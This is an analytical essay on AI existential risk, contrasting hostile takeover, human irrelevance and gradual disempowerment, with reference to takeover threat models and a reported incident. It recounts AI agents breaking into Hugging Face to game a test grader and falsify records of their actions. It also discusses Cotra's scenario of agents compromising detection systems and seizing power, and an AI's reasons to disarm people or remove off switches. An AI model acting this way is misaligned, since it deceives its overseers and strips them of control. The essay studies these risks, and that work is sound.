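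In the sixth memoir, the humans are allowed to do almost anything except alter the Ant Hill, which is sacred. They fill Mars and other planets with laboratories for protecting the ants and begin to guard against meteorites. The ants stay on Earth and know nothing about it. Conitzer thinks some people might accept this arrangement, but he points out that the ants might have liked to live on other planets too, even in slightly different nests.

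The last group of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, after some controversy, that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

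Conitzer concludes that no kind of alignment in his memoirs is fully satisfactory if the gap is really that wide. The comparison holds only if people could not follow what the AI was doing even with its help. He says they might be able to, since humans have language and can build on what others have learned, but he sees no good reason to be confident of it. If he is right to doubt it, people might not know whether they were living beside the equivalent of an anteater farm.

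The problem would be smaller for an AI that cared only enough to leave people alone. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one participant asks why someone afraid of misreading what aliens want couldn't simply avoid interfering with them. Such an AI would have to know that people need sunlight, air and a stable climate, which they could tell it, but it would not have to decide what they would want if they were wiser. It would not cure their diseases, though, and if something like the ants' fungus came along, they would have to deal with it on their own.

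## How irrelevance differs from hostile takeover

A superintelligence would start out on computers that people own and can switch off. Even if it had no interest in people, it might have to overpower them before it could safely ignore them. Most arguments about whether it would spare people are based on the assumption that it could already do as it liked.

### What counts as a takeover

Writers on AI risk usually define takeover by how AIs get power. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt defines it as misaligned AIs, outside the control of any group of humans, seizing effectively all the power of the civilisation that began on Earth. He excludes cases in which AIs buy this power from people and mostly keep to the deal, and cases in which uploaded humans hold an appreciable share of it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) similarly defines takeover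 as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. This definition excludes a dictator using AI to subdue everyone else, and a world that AI has made too complicated for people to steer.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, find that other writers usually use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI. They prefer to define control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could lose control without any AI gaining it. If an AI's factories ruined the world's harvests as a by-product, people would lose control of their food supply, even though the AI had no interest in running it. People might also be unable to constrain an AI and still get most of what they wanted, for example if it left for another star and did no damage on the way.

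*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists three outcomes that would end humanity's prospects: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent loss of influence over civilisation's future. It treats these separately from the routes that might lead to them. Hostile takeover and irrelevance differ in why the AI acts as it does. Either could lead to any of the three outcomes, so we could not tell from the number of deaths which had happened.

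### Hostility without hatred

Hostility can be a feeling or a strategy, and a hostile takeover requires only the strategy. A doctor treating tuberculosis plans against the bacteria without hating them. The doctor prescribes several drugs at once because the bacteria may resist any one of them, and changes the plan if tests show that they do. Similarly, an AI attempting a takeover chooses its plan partly to defeat whatever people might do to stop it. The paperclip maker, for example, seizes its power supply in case people cut it off.

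An AI could also be hostile in the sense of not liking humans very much, a possibility Christiano allows in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* Such an AI might harm people who posed no threat to it. Greenblatt treats this dislike as a separate cause of death from the takeover itself, and thinks it is much less likely to kill large numbers of people.

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did harm without any apparent ill will. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a METR report, concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how an automated program scored their tests, so that they could trick it into accepting their cheating. When agents wrote about falsifying records of their actions, the reasoning the investigators saw was always about fooling this program, never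 people.

The case is good evidence that AI agents can damage an organisation they have nothing against. The agents didn't treat Hugging Face as an enemy, but it was relevant to them because they thought it had information they could use. They wanted a passing score and weren't trying to rule anyone, but the case doesn't show what they would have done with much greater abilities or a larger goal. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances, or how their training had led to this behaviour. The researchers also depended on AI to read the enormous transcripts. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that the model they used had taken part in the attack, and that they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

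In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, however, one of the investigators compares the attack with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier and judges it "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (Cotra, 2026). Cotra expects that agents will soon be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then compromise the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models as the company handed over more of its work. The agents could also seize power over any governments and armies that had come to depend on those models by then.

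The agents would not need to hate anyone to do any of this. It would be enough that people were in a position to stop them. One reader of the post prefers to say that the system is trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information helps it do so. That is compatible with Cotra's account, because it describes a hostile strategy without hostile feelings. The 50% is a judgement about how far behaviour has changed, not a probability. The later steps are much more speculative, since the investigators found nothing resembling agents taking control of an army.

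### Three ways to lose power

Bales distinguishes between two kinds of power. Power over people is the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, while power to do things is the ability to act in a wide range of ways. He then describes three forms of human disempowerment.

The first is domination, or illegitimate power over someone. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but doesn't dominate them if they have agreed to this and the coach uses the power to help them. An AI that controlled people for its own purposes probably would dominate them. The second is incapacitation, the loss of the power to build a good life, including the power to get food and shelter and to form relationships. The third is disenfranchisement, the loss of humanity's influence over the course of civilisation.

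A hostile takeover would disenfranchise people almost by definition. It would probably involve domination too, because an AI would have reason to control people who might interfere with it. How far the AI incapacitated them would depend on its goals. Bales points out that an AI might only have to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do, and might pay people for any work it needed. An AI whose goal had no limit might instead make people work as hard as possible and suppress even minor interference.

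An AI to which people were irrelevant would have no reason to give them orders, so it would not actively dominate them. But some philosophers hold that being able to control someone illegitimately is domination, even if the ability is never used. On that view, the AI would still dominate people, who would be like tenants whose landlord has forgotten them but could evict them tomorrow. Whether people were incapacitated would depend on the resource premise (5), because an AI could deprive them of what they need even if they posed no threat and had nothing to offer, as Bales notes.

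Bales imagines people keeping most of Earth's resources while AIs use the rest of the Milky Way to build a galaxy-scale civilisation. People could still run a flourishing society, but they would almost certainly be disenfranchised, at least beyond Earth, and would have no say in nearly everything that happened. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment, partly because the answer depends on how bad we think it would be.

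He suggests two reasons why the AIs might leave Earth to people. The AIs might care slightly about human welfare, or people might have weapons that could survive an attack and strike back. People would not be irrelevant in either case. If they had such weapons, they would be safe because they were a threat, and they might lose that safety if the AIs found a defence.

Bales argues that AIs can gain power to do things without people losing any, though they can't gain power over people that way. A researcher who cures a cancer becomes richer and more capable, and so do the patients. Instrumental convergence gives an AI reason to seek power to do things, but the AI would have reason to seek power over people only if they could help or hinder it. Even so, gaining or using power to do things can hurt others, as when someone poisons a forest that other people live off.

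### The two scenarios compared

| | Hostile takeover | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI treat humans as opponents? | Yes. It plans around what they might do to stop it. | No. Its best plan is the same whatever they do. |
| Would human surrender change the outcome? | Perhaps, if the AI could rely on it. | No. |
| What does a wider capability gap do? | Makes winning easier, but gives the AI less reason to fight. | Makes people less useful and less dangerous, but may increase the harm the AI does by accident. |
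| What warning would there be? | Perhaps failed attempts by weaker AIs. A capable AI would have reason to hide its plans. | The AI would have no reason to hide, but people could no longer do anything to change its plans. |
| What would prevent it? | Goals that include people's welfare, close monitoring, limits on what AIs can reach, or a credible threat of retaliation. | Goals that include people's welfare, or a decision not to build such an AI. |

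Surrender would help only if people had something to give up. Christiano suggests that a fairly weak AI might make threats, and carry some of them out, to get people to back down. If people handed over a data centre, the AI might have no further reason to hurt them. Greenblatt adds that an AI might spare people for a time because it wanted human allies. But the AI would have to believe the surrender would last. A promise never to build another superintelligence would have to bind every government and company, and their successors, so an AI might insist on destroying the factories as well.

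If people were irrelevant, surrendering would change nothing, just as ants can't save their nest by surrendering to the builders of a road.

A warning is useful only while people can act on it. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that before an AI capable of wiping out humanity appeared, an earlier one would often have tried and failed, which might give people a frightening but survivable lesson. Cotra is less hopeful, because later groups of agents might cover their tracks better and companies might play down what they found. An AI to which people were irrelevant could build its factories and rockets in full view. If people could stop it once they saw these, they would still be a threat to it and so would not be irrelevant. Useful warnings would have to come earlier, perhaps while the AI still depended on power stations that people ran.

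Most measures against takeover work by giving people some power over the AI. Bales notes that an AI that used force would risk retaliation from people, helped by any other AIs they still controlled, so it might do better to trade. An off switch gives people similar power. These measures keep people relevant, but they also give a misaligned AI a reason to disarm them. If an AI instead protected people because it cared enough about their welfare, it would have no reason to take that protection away.

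### Would people still be a threat?

The main difficulty for the threat premise (4) is Soares's point, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, that people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. Even an AI indifferent to people would have reason to stop them.

He considers three ways to do this. The AI could make everything it built strong enough to withstand any later superintelligence. It could watch people closely enough to detect and shut down every attempt to build one, despite their efforts to evade it. Or it could take people apart for materials, which he thinks would be much easier and would not leave "clever antagonists" behind it.

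Christiano replies that for a very powerful AI the saving would be too small to matter. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion. A weak AI, however, might be unable to make sure people were harmless without killing them, and killing most of them might be the easiest way to win a conflict.

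Soares and Christiano are partly answering different questions. Soares is writing about an AI that is completely indifferent to people, which would choose whichever safe option used the fewest resources, even if it saved only a trillionth of what it had. Christiano has in mind an AI with some slight preference about people. If containing people took so little, an AI with a slight preference for their survival would contain them, while an AI with no preference might kill them to save those resources.

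Neither answer supports premise 4, because an AI that contains people has to plan around them. Suppose that *p* is the chance that people would seriously interfere if the AI took no precautions. Let *L* be the share of its resources it would lose if they did, and *c* the share it would use up by preventing it. If its goal gives equal value to every unit of resources and the precautions work, they are worth taking whenever

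*pL* > *c*.

If *c* is a trillionth, as Christiano's estimate roughly suggests, and *L* is a thousandth, the AI should take precautions when *p* is above one in a billion. His figures are a good argument that a powerful AI would not have to kill people, but they also make it very hard for people to be irrelevant.

This also bears on what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, the range of capability in which an AI has both the ability and a motive to take power over people. An AI below the zone is too weak to do so. An AI above it has little reason to control people, because it is so capable that it has little to gain from their work and little to fear from them. Bales is not sure that the zone exists, because any AI strong enough to overpower people might already be so capable that it doesn't need to.

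The inequality suggests a problem with the upper edge of the zone. People pose less of a threat to a more capable AI, so *p* falls, but the AI can also guard against them more easily, so *c* falls too. If both fell at the same rate, becoming more capable would never remove the AI's reason to take precautions. Bales partly avoids this problem by distinguishing broad goals from narrow ones. A stock-trading system with a broad goal might try to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, while one with a narrow goal might only give advice on a single trade within the next minute. He assumes that an AI with a narrow goal would not care about tiny changes in its chance of success, and such an AI could leave the zone at the top.

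An AI with broad goals might still ignore people if it already had the defences it needed. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* says the machines needed to police humans would just be more copies of secure systems that an AI society would have everywhere. If the AI had built those systems to protect itself from other AIs, or from aliens, a new superintelligence on Earth might pose no extra danger. The AI would not have to plan for what people did, because the same defences would work with or without people. Of Soares's three options, only the hardest would make people irrelevant, and only if the AI had some other reason to choose it.

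### Takeover first, irrelevance afterwards

An AI could treat people as opponents only temporarily. In a footnote, Bales suggests that an AI passing through the Goldilocks zone might disempower people until it had become so capable that they posed no threat and offered no opportunities. It might then leave them alone, particularly if its goals were narrow.

While people could still shut the AI down, it would have reason to hide its plans, and then to seize or replace whatever it needed. Once it had its own industry and had secured that industry against attack, it could stop guarding against people.

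A superintelligence could therefore be hostile to people in its first year even if it ignored them by its hundredth. People would have to survive the takeover to benefit from being ignored, and the survivors might have lost their cities or their computers. Greenblatt expects a larger share of people to die in the takeover if the AIs are less powerful, because weaker AIs would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing people. The AI most likely to treat people as enemies might thus be much weaker than the superintelligence in the irrelevance scenario.

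If AI improved gradually, some system would probably pass through this dangerous stage. In a very fast intelligence explosion, an AI might pass through the stage before acting against anyone. People would then avoid the fighting, but they would be no better protected from what the AI built afterwards. Bales points out that if people are of no value to an AI, it has one less reason to avoid harming them.

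The change might not be permanent either. If people recovered and began building advanced AI again, they could become a threat, and the first AI might return to disarm them. It could avoid this by watching them, but then it would still be taking them into account.

### War between AIs

People could also die as bystanders in a war between AIs, which Christiano thinks is the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs might have to expand quickly or seize resources from humans in order to win.

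Suppose two equally powerful AIs each double the size of their industry every month, and one waits a month to avoid ruining Earth. Its industry ends up half the size of the other's, so its share of the total falls from a half to a third. An AI with no rival would lose almost nothing by waiting that long. An AI that would gladly spare people in peacetime might therefore not risk doing so during a war with a rival.

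In a war between two AIs, people might be irrelevant throughout. If neither AI could use them or had to fear them, both could plan without considering them, much as two armies might fight across a field without thinking about the ants. Or one AI might recruit people as allies, which would make them targets for the other.

Soares doesn't expect long wars over resources. In his reply to Christiano, he says they probably disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage, since an AI that gained one early would end any conflict quickly. A commenter on the essay puts the chance of several competing groups at no more than 80%, and can easily imagine only one AI.

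The same commenter thinks that even competing AIs would very probably work together to disempower humans. European colonial powers constantly fought one another, and members of the same conquistador expedition sometimes did too, but they still conquered the people they found. Other commenters suggest that AIs could agree to divide up the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Someone replies that it isn't clear why AIs would find it easier to cooperate with one another than with humans, who might have AI tools of their own.

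Bales thinks the effect of having several AIs depends partly on whether humans have anything to offer an alliance and whether AIs have better ways of making agreements with one another. Humans might be able to join some AIs against others. But having several AIs could also weaken the protection humans get from trade. Bales cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many countries can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on peace with any one partner. An AI that could buy what it needed from other AIs would lose little by breaking off relations with people.

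## Losing importance gradually, without a single superintelligence

People could also stop mattering without any AI deciding to stop dealing with them. Employers, governments and audiences might choose AI over people in one job after another, for ordinary reasons such as price, until they depended on people for almost nothing. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could permanently end human influence over society, even if AI improved slowly and no AI ever tried to seize power.

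### Why institutions serve people now

Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees it. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also do so without meaning to, because the systems need human work and thought to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that it is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

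A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because someone pays them to work. Consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy, and labour's share of national output has stayed around 60% for over a century. If AI did the work, most of that income would stop going to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers wanted.

Culture depends on people too. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, often because they help the people who adopt them. The spread of harmful ones has been limited because a belief that destroyed its believers would have nobody left to pass it on. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, so an idea might one day spread without human believers.

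Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody or hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. People did most of the spreading, so this is only weak evidence that culture could function without them.

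Competition would push institutions to replace people with AI. A company that had people check every decision would be slower than a rival that didn't. Employers must pay human workers a minimum wage and social security contributions, but few such rules apply to AI. Expectations of automation would speed it up. A student who thought AI would soon do accounting would not spend years learning it, and the resulting shortage of accountants would give firms another reason to automate.

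The early stages might look encouraging. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by economists, wages rise at first as AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over every task.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

AI could remove a government's financial incentive to fund schools and hospitals. Suppose a government can spend $10 billion a year on them, and the healthier, better-educated workforce pays an extra $15 billion a year in taxes on wages. Even a ruler who cared only about revenue would spend the money. If AI then takes over most work, and the same spending raises only $1.5 billion in extra taxes, the ruler loses $8.5 billion a year. Building power stations for the AI companies that pay most of the tax would bring in more revenue. The ruler would then keep the schools and hospitals open only if he cared about the citizens or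 they could force him to.

Citizens' power to make demands of their government has rested partly on soldiers and police, who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd that could include their friends and relatives. Autonomous weapons would give the government a force without such ties, and AI surveillance might identify organisers before anyone marched. Citizens could still vote, but their ministers might depend on AI to draft laws and even to explain what the law was.

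Kulveit and colleagues support this with history. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even South Korea and Taiwan, then autocracies, invested in education, and both became democracies within two generations. In "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income, governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

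The evidence is suggestive, but dependence can't be the whole explanation. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, although it had strong institutions before it found the oil and still needed its workers. Most rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who neither work nor fight, but pensioners vote, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old. No government has yet been able to do without all of its citizens, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would treat them.

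### How the drift could spread

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the connections that might let a healthy part of society correct the others can also do harm. Governments regulate markets and voters can replace governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both governments and public attitudes. If AI companies became much richer than everyone else, they could likewise pay for campaigns against the rules that limited them.

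Solving the problem in one part of society can create it in another. A government might tax AI companies and give every citizen an income, which would prevent poverty. But citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, and it could threaten to cut off their income. A government that protected people from manipulative AI content would also gain power over what they could read.

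Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may still live well. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs or keep their basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People may be richer than today, but AI systems make most decisions and control more of the spending. | People can't afford land, energy or other necessities, although the economy is growing. |
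| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins of a culture that AI mostly produces. | People can't understand most culture, or AI systems use it to manipulate them. |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but votes change very little. | The state treats citizens as a nuisance and governs them by laws they can't follow. |

The paper compares relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped them make more elaborate traditional art and strengthen ties between tribes, but they remain marginal within the countries where they live.

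Relative disempowerment could become absolute because people need land, energy and materials that AI-run businesses could also use. If those businesses could always outbid people, markets would direct resources away from people without anyone intending to harm them. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually give up control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. That is his personal judgement, and their paper gives no probability of its own.

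### Irrelevance without an indifferent mind

Gradual disempowerment requires only part of the sidelining argument. People must become much less useful (premise 3) and less able to resist (premise 4), but no AI has to be more capable than all of humanity together, be indifferent to people, or ignore them. It could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked and some cared about their users.

Chin and colleagues argue that AI far below the level of superintelligence can already cause people to lose some control. They add that one group can keep control while another loses it. For example, a president with an AI-run army might be very powerful while the country's citizens had almost no influence.

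The definition of irrelevance used for a superintelligence doesn't fit a whole economy, because an economy has no plan of its own. But we can ask whether each company or government would act differently if people stopped working, buying or voting. As gradual disempowerment went on, fewer of them would.

The two scenarios could also happen one after the other. If factories, power stations and armies already ran without people when a superintelligence appeared, it would have much less to take from humans by force.

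### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas does little harm but the total does a great deal.

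The paperclip maximiser is a decisive risk, in which one superintelligence causes the disaster. The effects spread quickly through every system the AI can reach, and nothing counteracts them strongly enough to stop them. In an accumulative risk, many different AI systems each disrupt a part of society, and the disruptions gradually make one another worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with an imaginary world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake images and stories have ruined public debate, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

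One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it doesn't show that a worldwide collapse would be permanent.

Gradual disempowerment is accumulative in that it has many causes, but it needs no trigger and no collapse. People could lose their influence while the economy kept growing and the electricity stayed on. Writers sometimes combine this gradual loss of influence with an eventual collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of disruptions that ends in a critical event, but illustrates it with people who lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live.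 It classes the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, which is true with or without a critical event.

### Would aligned AI keep people in control?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not remain in charge even if every AI did what its owner wanted, because society as a whole could still move away from what people want.

Suppose two shipping companies have perfectly obedient AIs, and both owners would like to keep their human staff. If only one company keeps its staff, it will have higher costs and lose customers to the other. Each AI honestly advises its owner to replace the staff, and each owner agrees. Neither AI has disobeyed, but both owners like the result less than what they had before. They could avoid it only through an agreement or law that bound them both.

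Aligned AI might help people reach such agreements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. The outcome depends largely on whether AI improves cooperation faster than it intensifies competition. A single aligned superintelligence might enforce an agreement on everyone, but people would keep their influence only if they could later overrule the superintelligence.

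*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls this a major problem even in worlds that would otherwise have survived AI's more sudden dangers, and finds no good solution among those proposed. Kulveit and colleagues don't think their own proposals solve it either. They expect limits on AI and taxes on its profits to work mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it. A country that gave up AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens could also fall behind countries that didn't.

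### Would owning capital protect people?

People might instead live off shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital could keep people comfortable but doubt it would keep them influential. They cite the same comparison with England's landowners as the essay on capital ownership does.

People could grow richer and still lose influence. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that AI systems which effectively own themselves start with 1% of the world's wealth and increase it by 25% a year, while people start with the other 99% and increase theirs by 3% a year. After thirty years, people would be more than twice as rich but would own less than a quarter of the world's wealth.

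The result depends on AIs being able to own property. If people owned every company, all the profits would belong to people, though perhaps to very few of them. The objection is fairly strong as long as the law prevents AIs from owning property and owners can still direct their companies. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners could direct them for long, because AI systems would make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to check. An owner who approved whatever the AI proposed would still receive dividends but would have given up most control.

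### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Jedlička criticised both accounts for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička objects that their feedback loops only ever make the danger worse, and that they leave out the social processes that might slow or reverse it.

Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička argues that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. These professionals might clash with people whose livelihoods depended on the AI industry. Resistance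 would also differ between countries, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government keeps tighter control of both companies and public debate. Fear of advanced AI could even cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrived.

The criticism is partly right. Neither account works out who would resist, when, or what they would need to win. But Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, regulation and revolution at some length. They expect people to resist but think resistance would become less effective, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

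Jedlička's examples also suggest that resistance is most likely to work early, when the harm is still small and fewer people see a reason to resist. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Hollywood's writers had bargaining power because the studios still needed their scripts, but a strike by people whose work nobody needs puts no pressure on anyone.

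*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes one way that governments could lose the ability to correct course. Officials concentrate on visible crises, so analysts who might have prevented slower problems move into emergency work or leave. Eventually nobody in government has the expertise to challenge an AI's decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, it takes 15 to 20 years for human capacity to fall too low to recover, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

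### Evidence from real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues), published in January 2026, was the first large study of disempowerment in everyday use of AI. It analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, Claude's developer, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

In this study, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out conversations with hardly any such potential, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within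 one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
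| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable | About 0.3% |

In the worst cases, Claude told users that their fears of persecution were "CONFIRMED", or wrote messages that users sent to partners and relatives and then regretted. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development. The rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Actual harm is probably undercounted, since users who regret following advice may never return to say so.

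Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not tell why, and the kinds of people who left ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that people may hand over decisions willingly, although some might have been right to want the help.

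The study measured what happened in single conversations, not wages, elections or control of companies, so it does little to test the claim about society. By its definition, someone who understands their situation and acts on their own values is empowered even if they have very little power to change that situation. A citizen of the AI-run state with no job and a meaningless vote could count as fully empowered. The definition could also count someone as disempowered because a chatbot misled them, even if their employer couldn't do without their work.

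Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI competes with people directly, people who use AI will probably compete with people who don't. If the AI users did better but their work no longer reflected their own values, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from what people wanted. The study has no data on whether this is happening. To detect it, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand.

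## Would being sidelined be a catastrophe?

People who had lost all influence over the future might still live well. Suppose that nobody is killed, harvests are good and families carry on as before, but everything important happens elsewhere and people have no say in it. Whether this is a catastrophe depends partly on whether we compare it with life today or with what humanity might otherwise have become.

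### A catastrophe without deaths

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe, but only annihilation requires anyone to die. One of Bostrom's examples is a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to stop technological progress for good. He compares it to *Brave New World*, the Aldous Huxley novel in which most citizens are healthy and content.

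Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) roughly estimates how much potential could be lost. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people live on it at a time, there will be about 10¹⁶ more human lives. His lower bounds for the whole reachable universe are far higher.

| Future | Lives of about a century | Share that life on Earth alone would provide |
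|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | All of it |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³² | One part in 10¹⁶ |
| Minds running on computers across the reachable universe | 10⁵² | One part in 10³⁶ |

People who could never leave Earth might have a billion good years and still miss almost everything that was possible. If humanity's potential means what humans and their descendants could become, permanent confinement to Earth would be an existential catastrophe even if no one died.

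Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life originating on Earth, not as the human species. A superintelligence that people built would presumably count, so what it did with the rest of the universe would matter too. If it made paperclips, the result would be what Bostrom calls a flawed realization, in which a civilisation masters technology but achieves only a small part of the possible value and can't correct this. If it created vast numbers of happy minds, most of the possible value might be achieved even if humans stayed on Earth. His definition alone therefore doesn't settle whether being sidelined would be a catastrophe.

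### The cosmic endowment and the people alive now

Soares cares most about the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could eventually reach. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says humanity might still get some kind of future, such as an alien zoo or an asteroid converted into a computer. He hasn't thought much about which is more likely, because it "doesn't much matter" compared with securing the endowment.

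The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, made a similar argument about nuclear war. He thought the difference between a war that killed 99% of people and one that killed everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only killing everyone would end human history. A war that killed 99% of people today would kill about eight billion, but if the survivors recovered and their descendants settled the universe, there could still be 10³² lives. Comfortable confinement by a superintelligence would kill nobody but prevent nearly all of those lives, so by Parfit's reasoning it would be far worse than the war, unless the AI created something equally valuable.

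One commenter on Soares's essay objects that most people care much more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. The commenter argues that warning people AI will almost certainly kill everyone, when survival is quite likely, could frighten them into supporting a cause they care much less about, and compares this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the latest emissions target would soon kill everyone. Another commenter thinks Soares has moved from arguing that AI would kill people to arguing that the outcome would be pretty bad even if it didn't.

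Soares denies misleading anyone. He agrees that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he means that it will be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, but he does mean death, and he thinks confinement is unlikely. He also doubts that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and those they love. He accepts that many say they do, but guesses that on reflection they would realise they were mistaken.

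Even if he is right about that, people have to act on warnings using the values they have now. The two losses can also have very different probabilities. Greenblatt expects about half of everyone alive to die if AIs seize power, but someone with Soares's priorities could regard almost every such takeover as a near-total loss. The public couldn't tell from a single figure for the chance of "doom" which loss it described. Christiano disagrees with Soares about how likely people are to die, but he also cares about more than survival and says he wants humanity to build "an excellent and flourishing civilization".

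The disagreement is partly about ethics. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* distinguishes three families of views, two of which regard extinction as bad or potentially bad. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, for example because it involves suffering and early deaths. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of everything that would then never exist. Someone with an equivalence view would probably not think it bad if humans never settled other galaxies, provided nobody was hurt. Bostrom, by contrast, counts a life that hasn't begun as equal to one that has in his figures.

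He argues that people now alive also have a personal stake in the endowment. With advanced technology they might live indefinitely, perhaps as software, and more resources could give them more life. But they could gain an enormous amount from a tiny share of the universe. A single galaxy of 100 billion stars would provide a dozen stars for everyone alive today.

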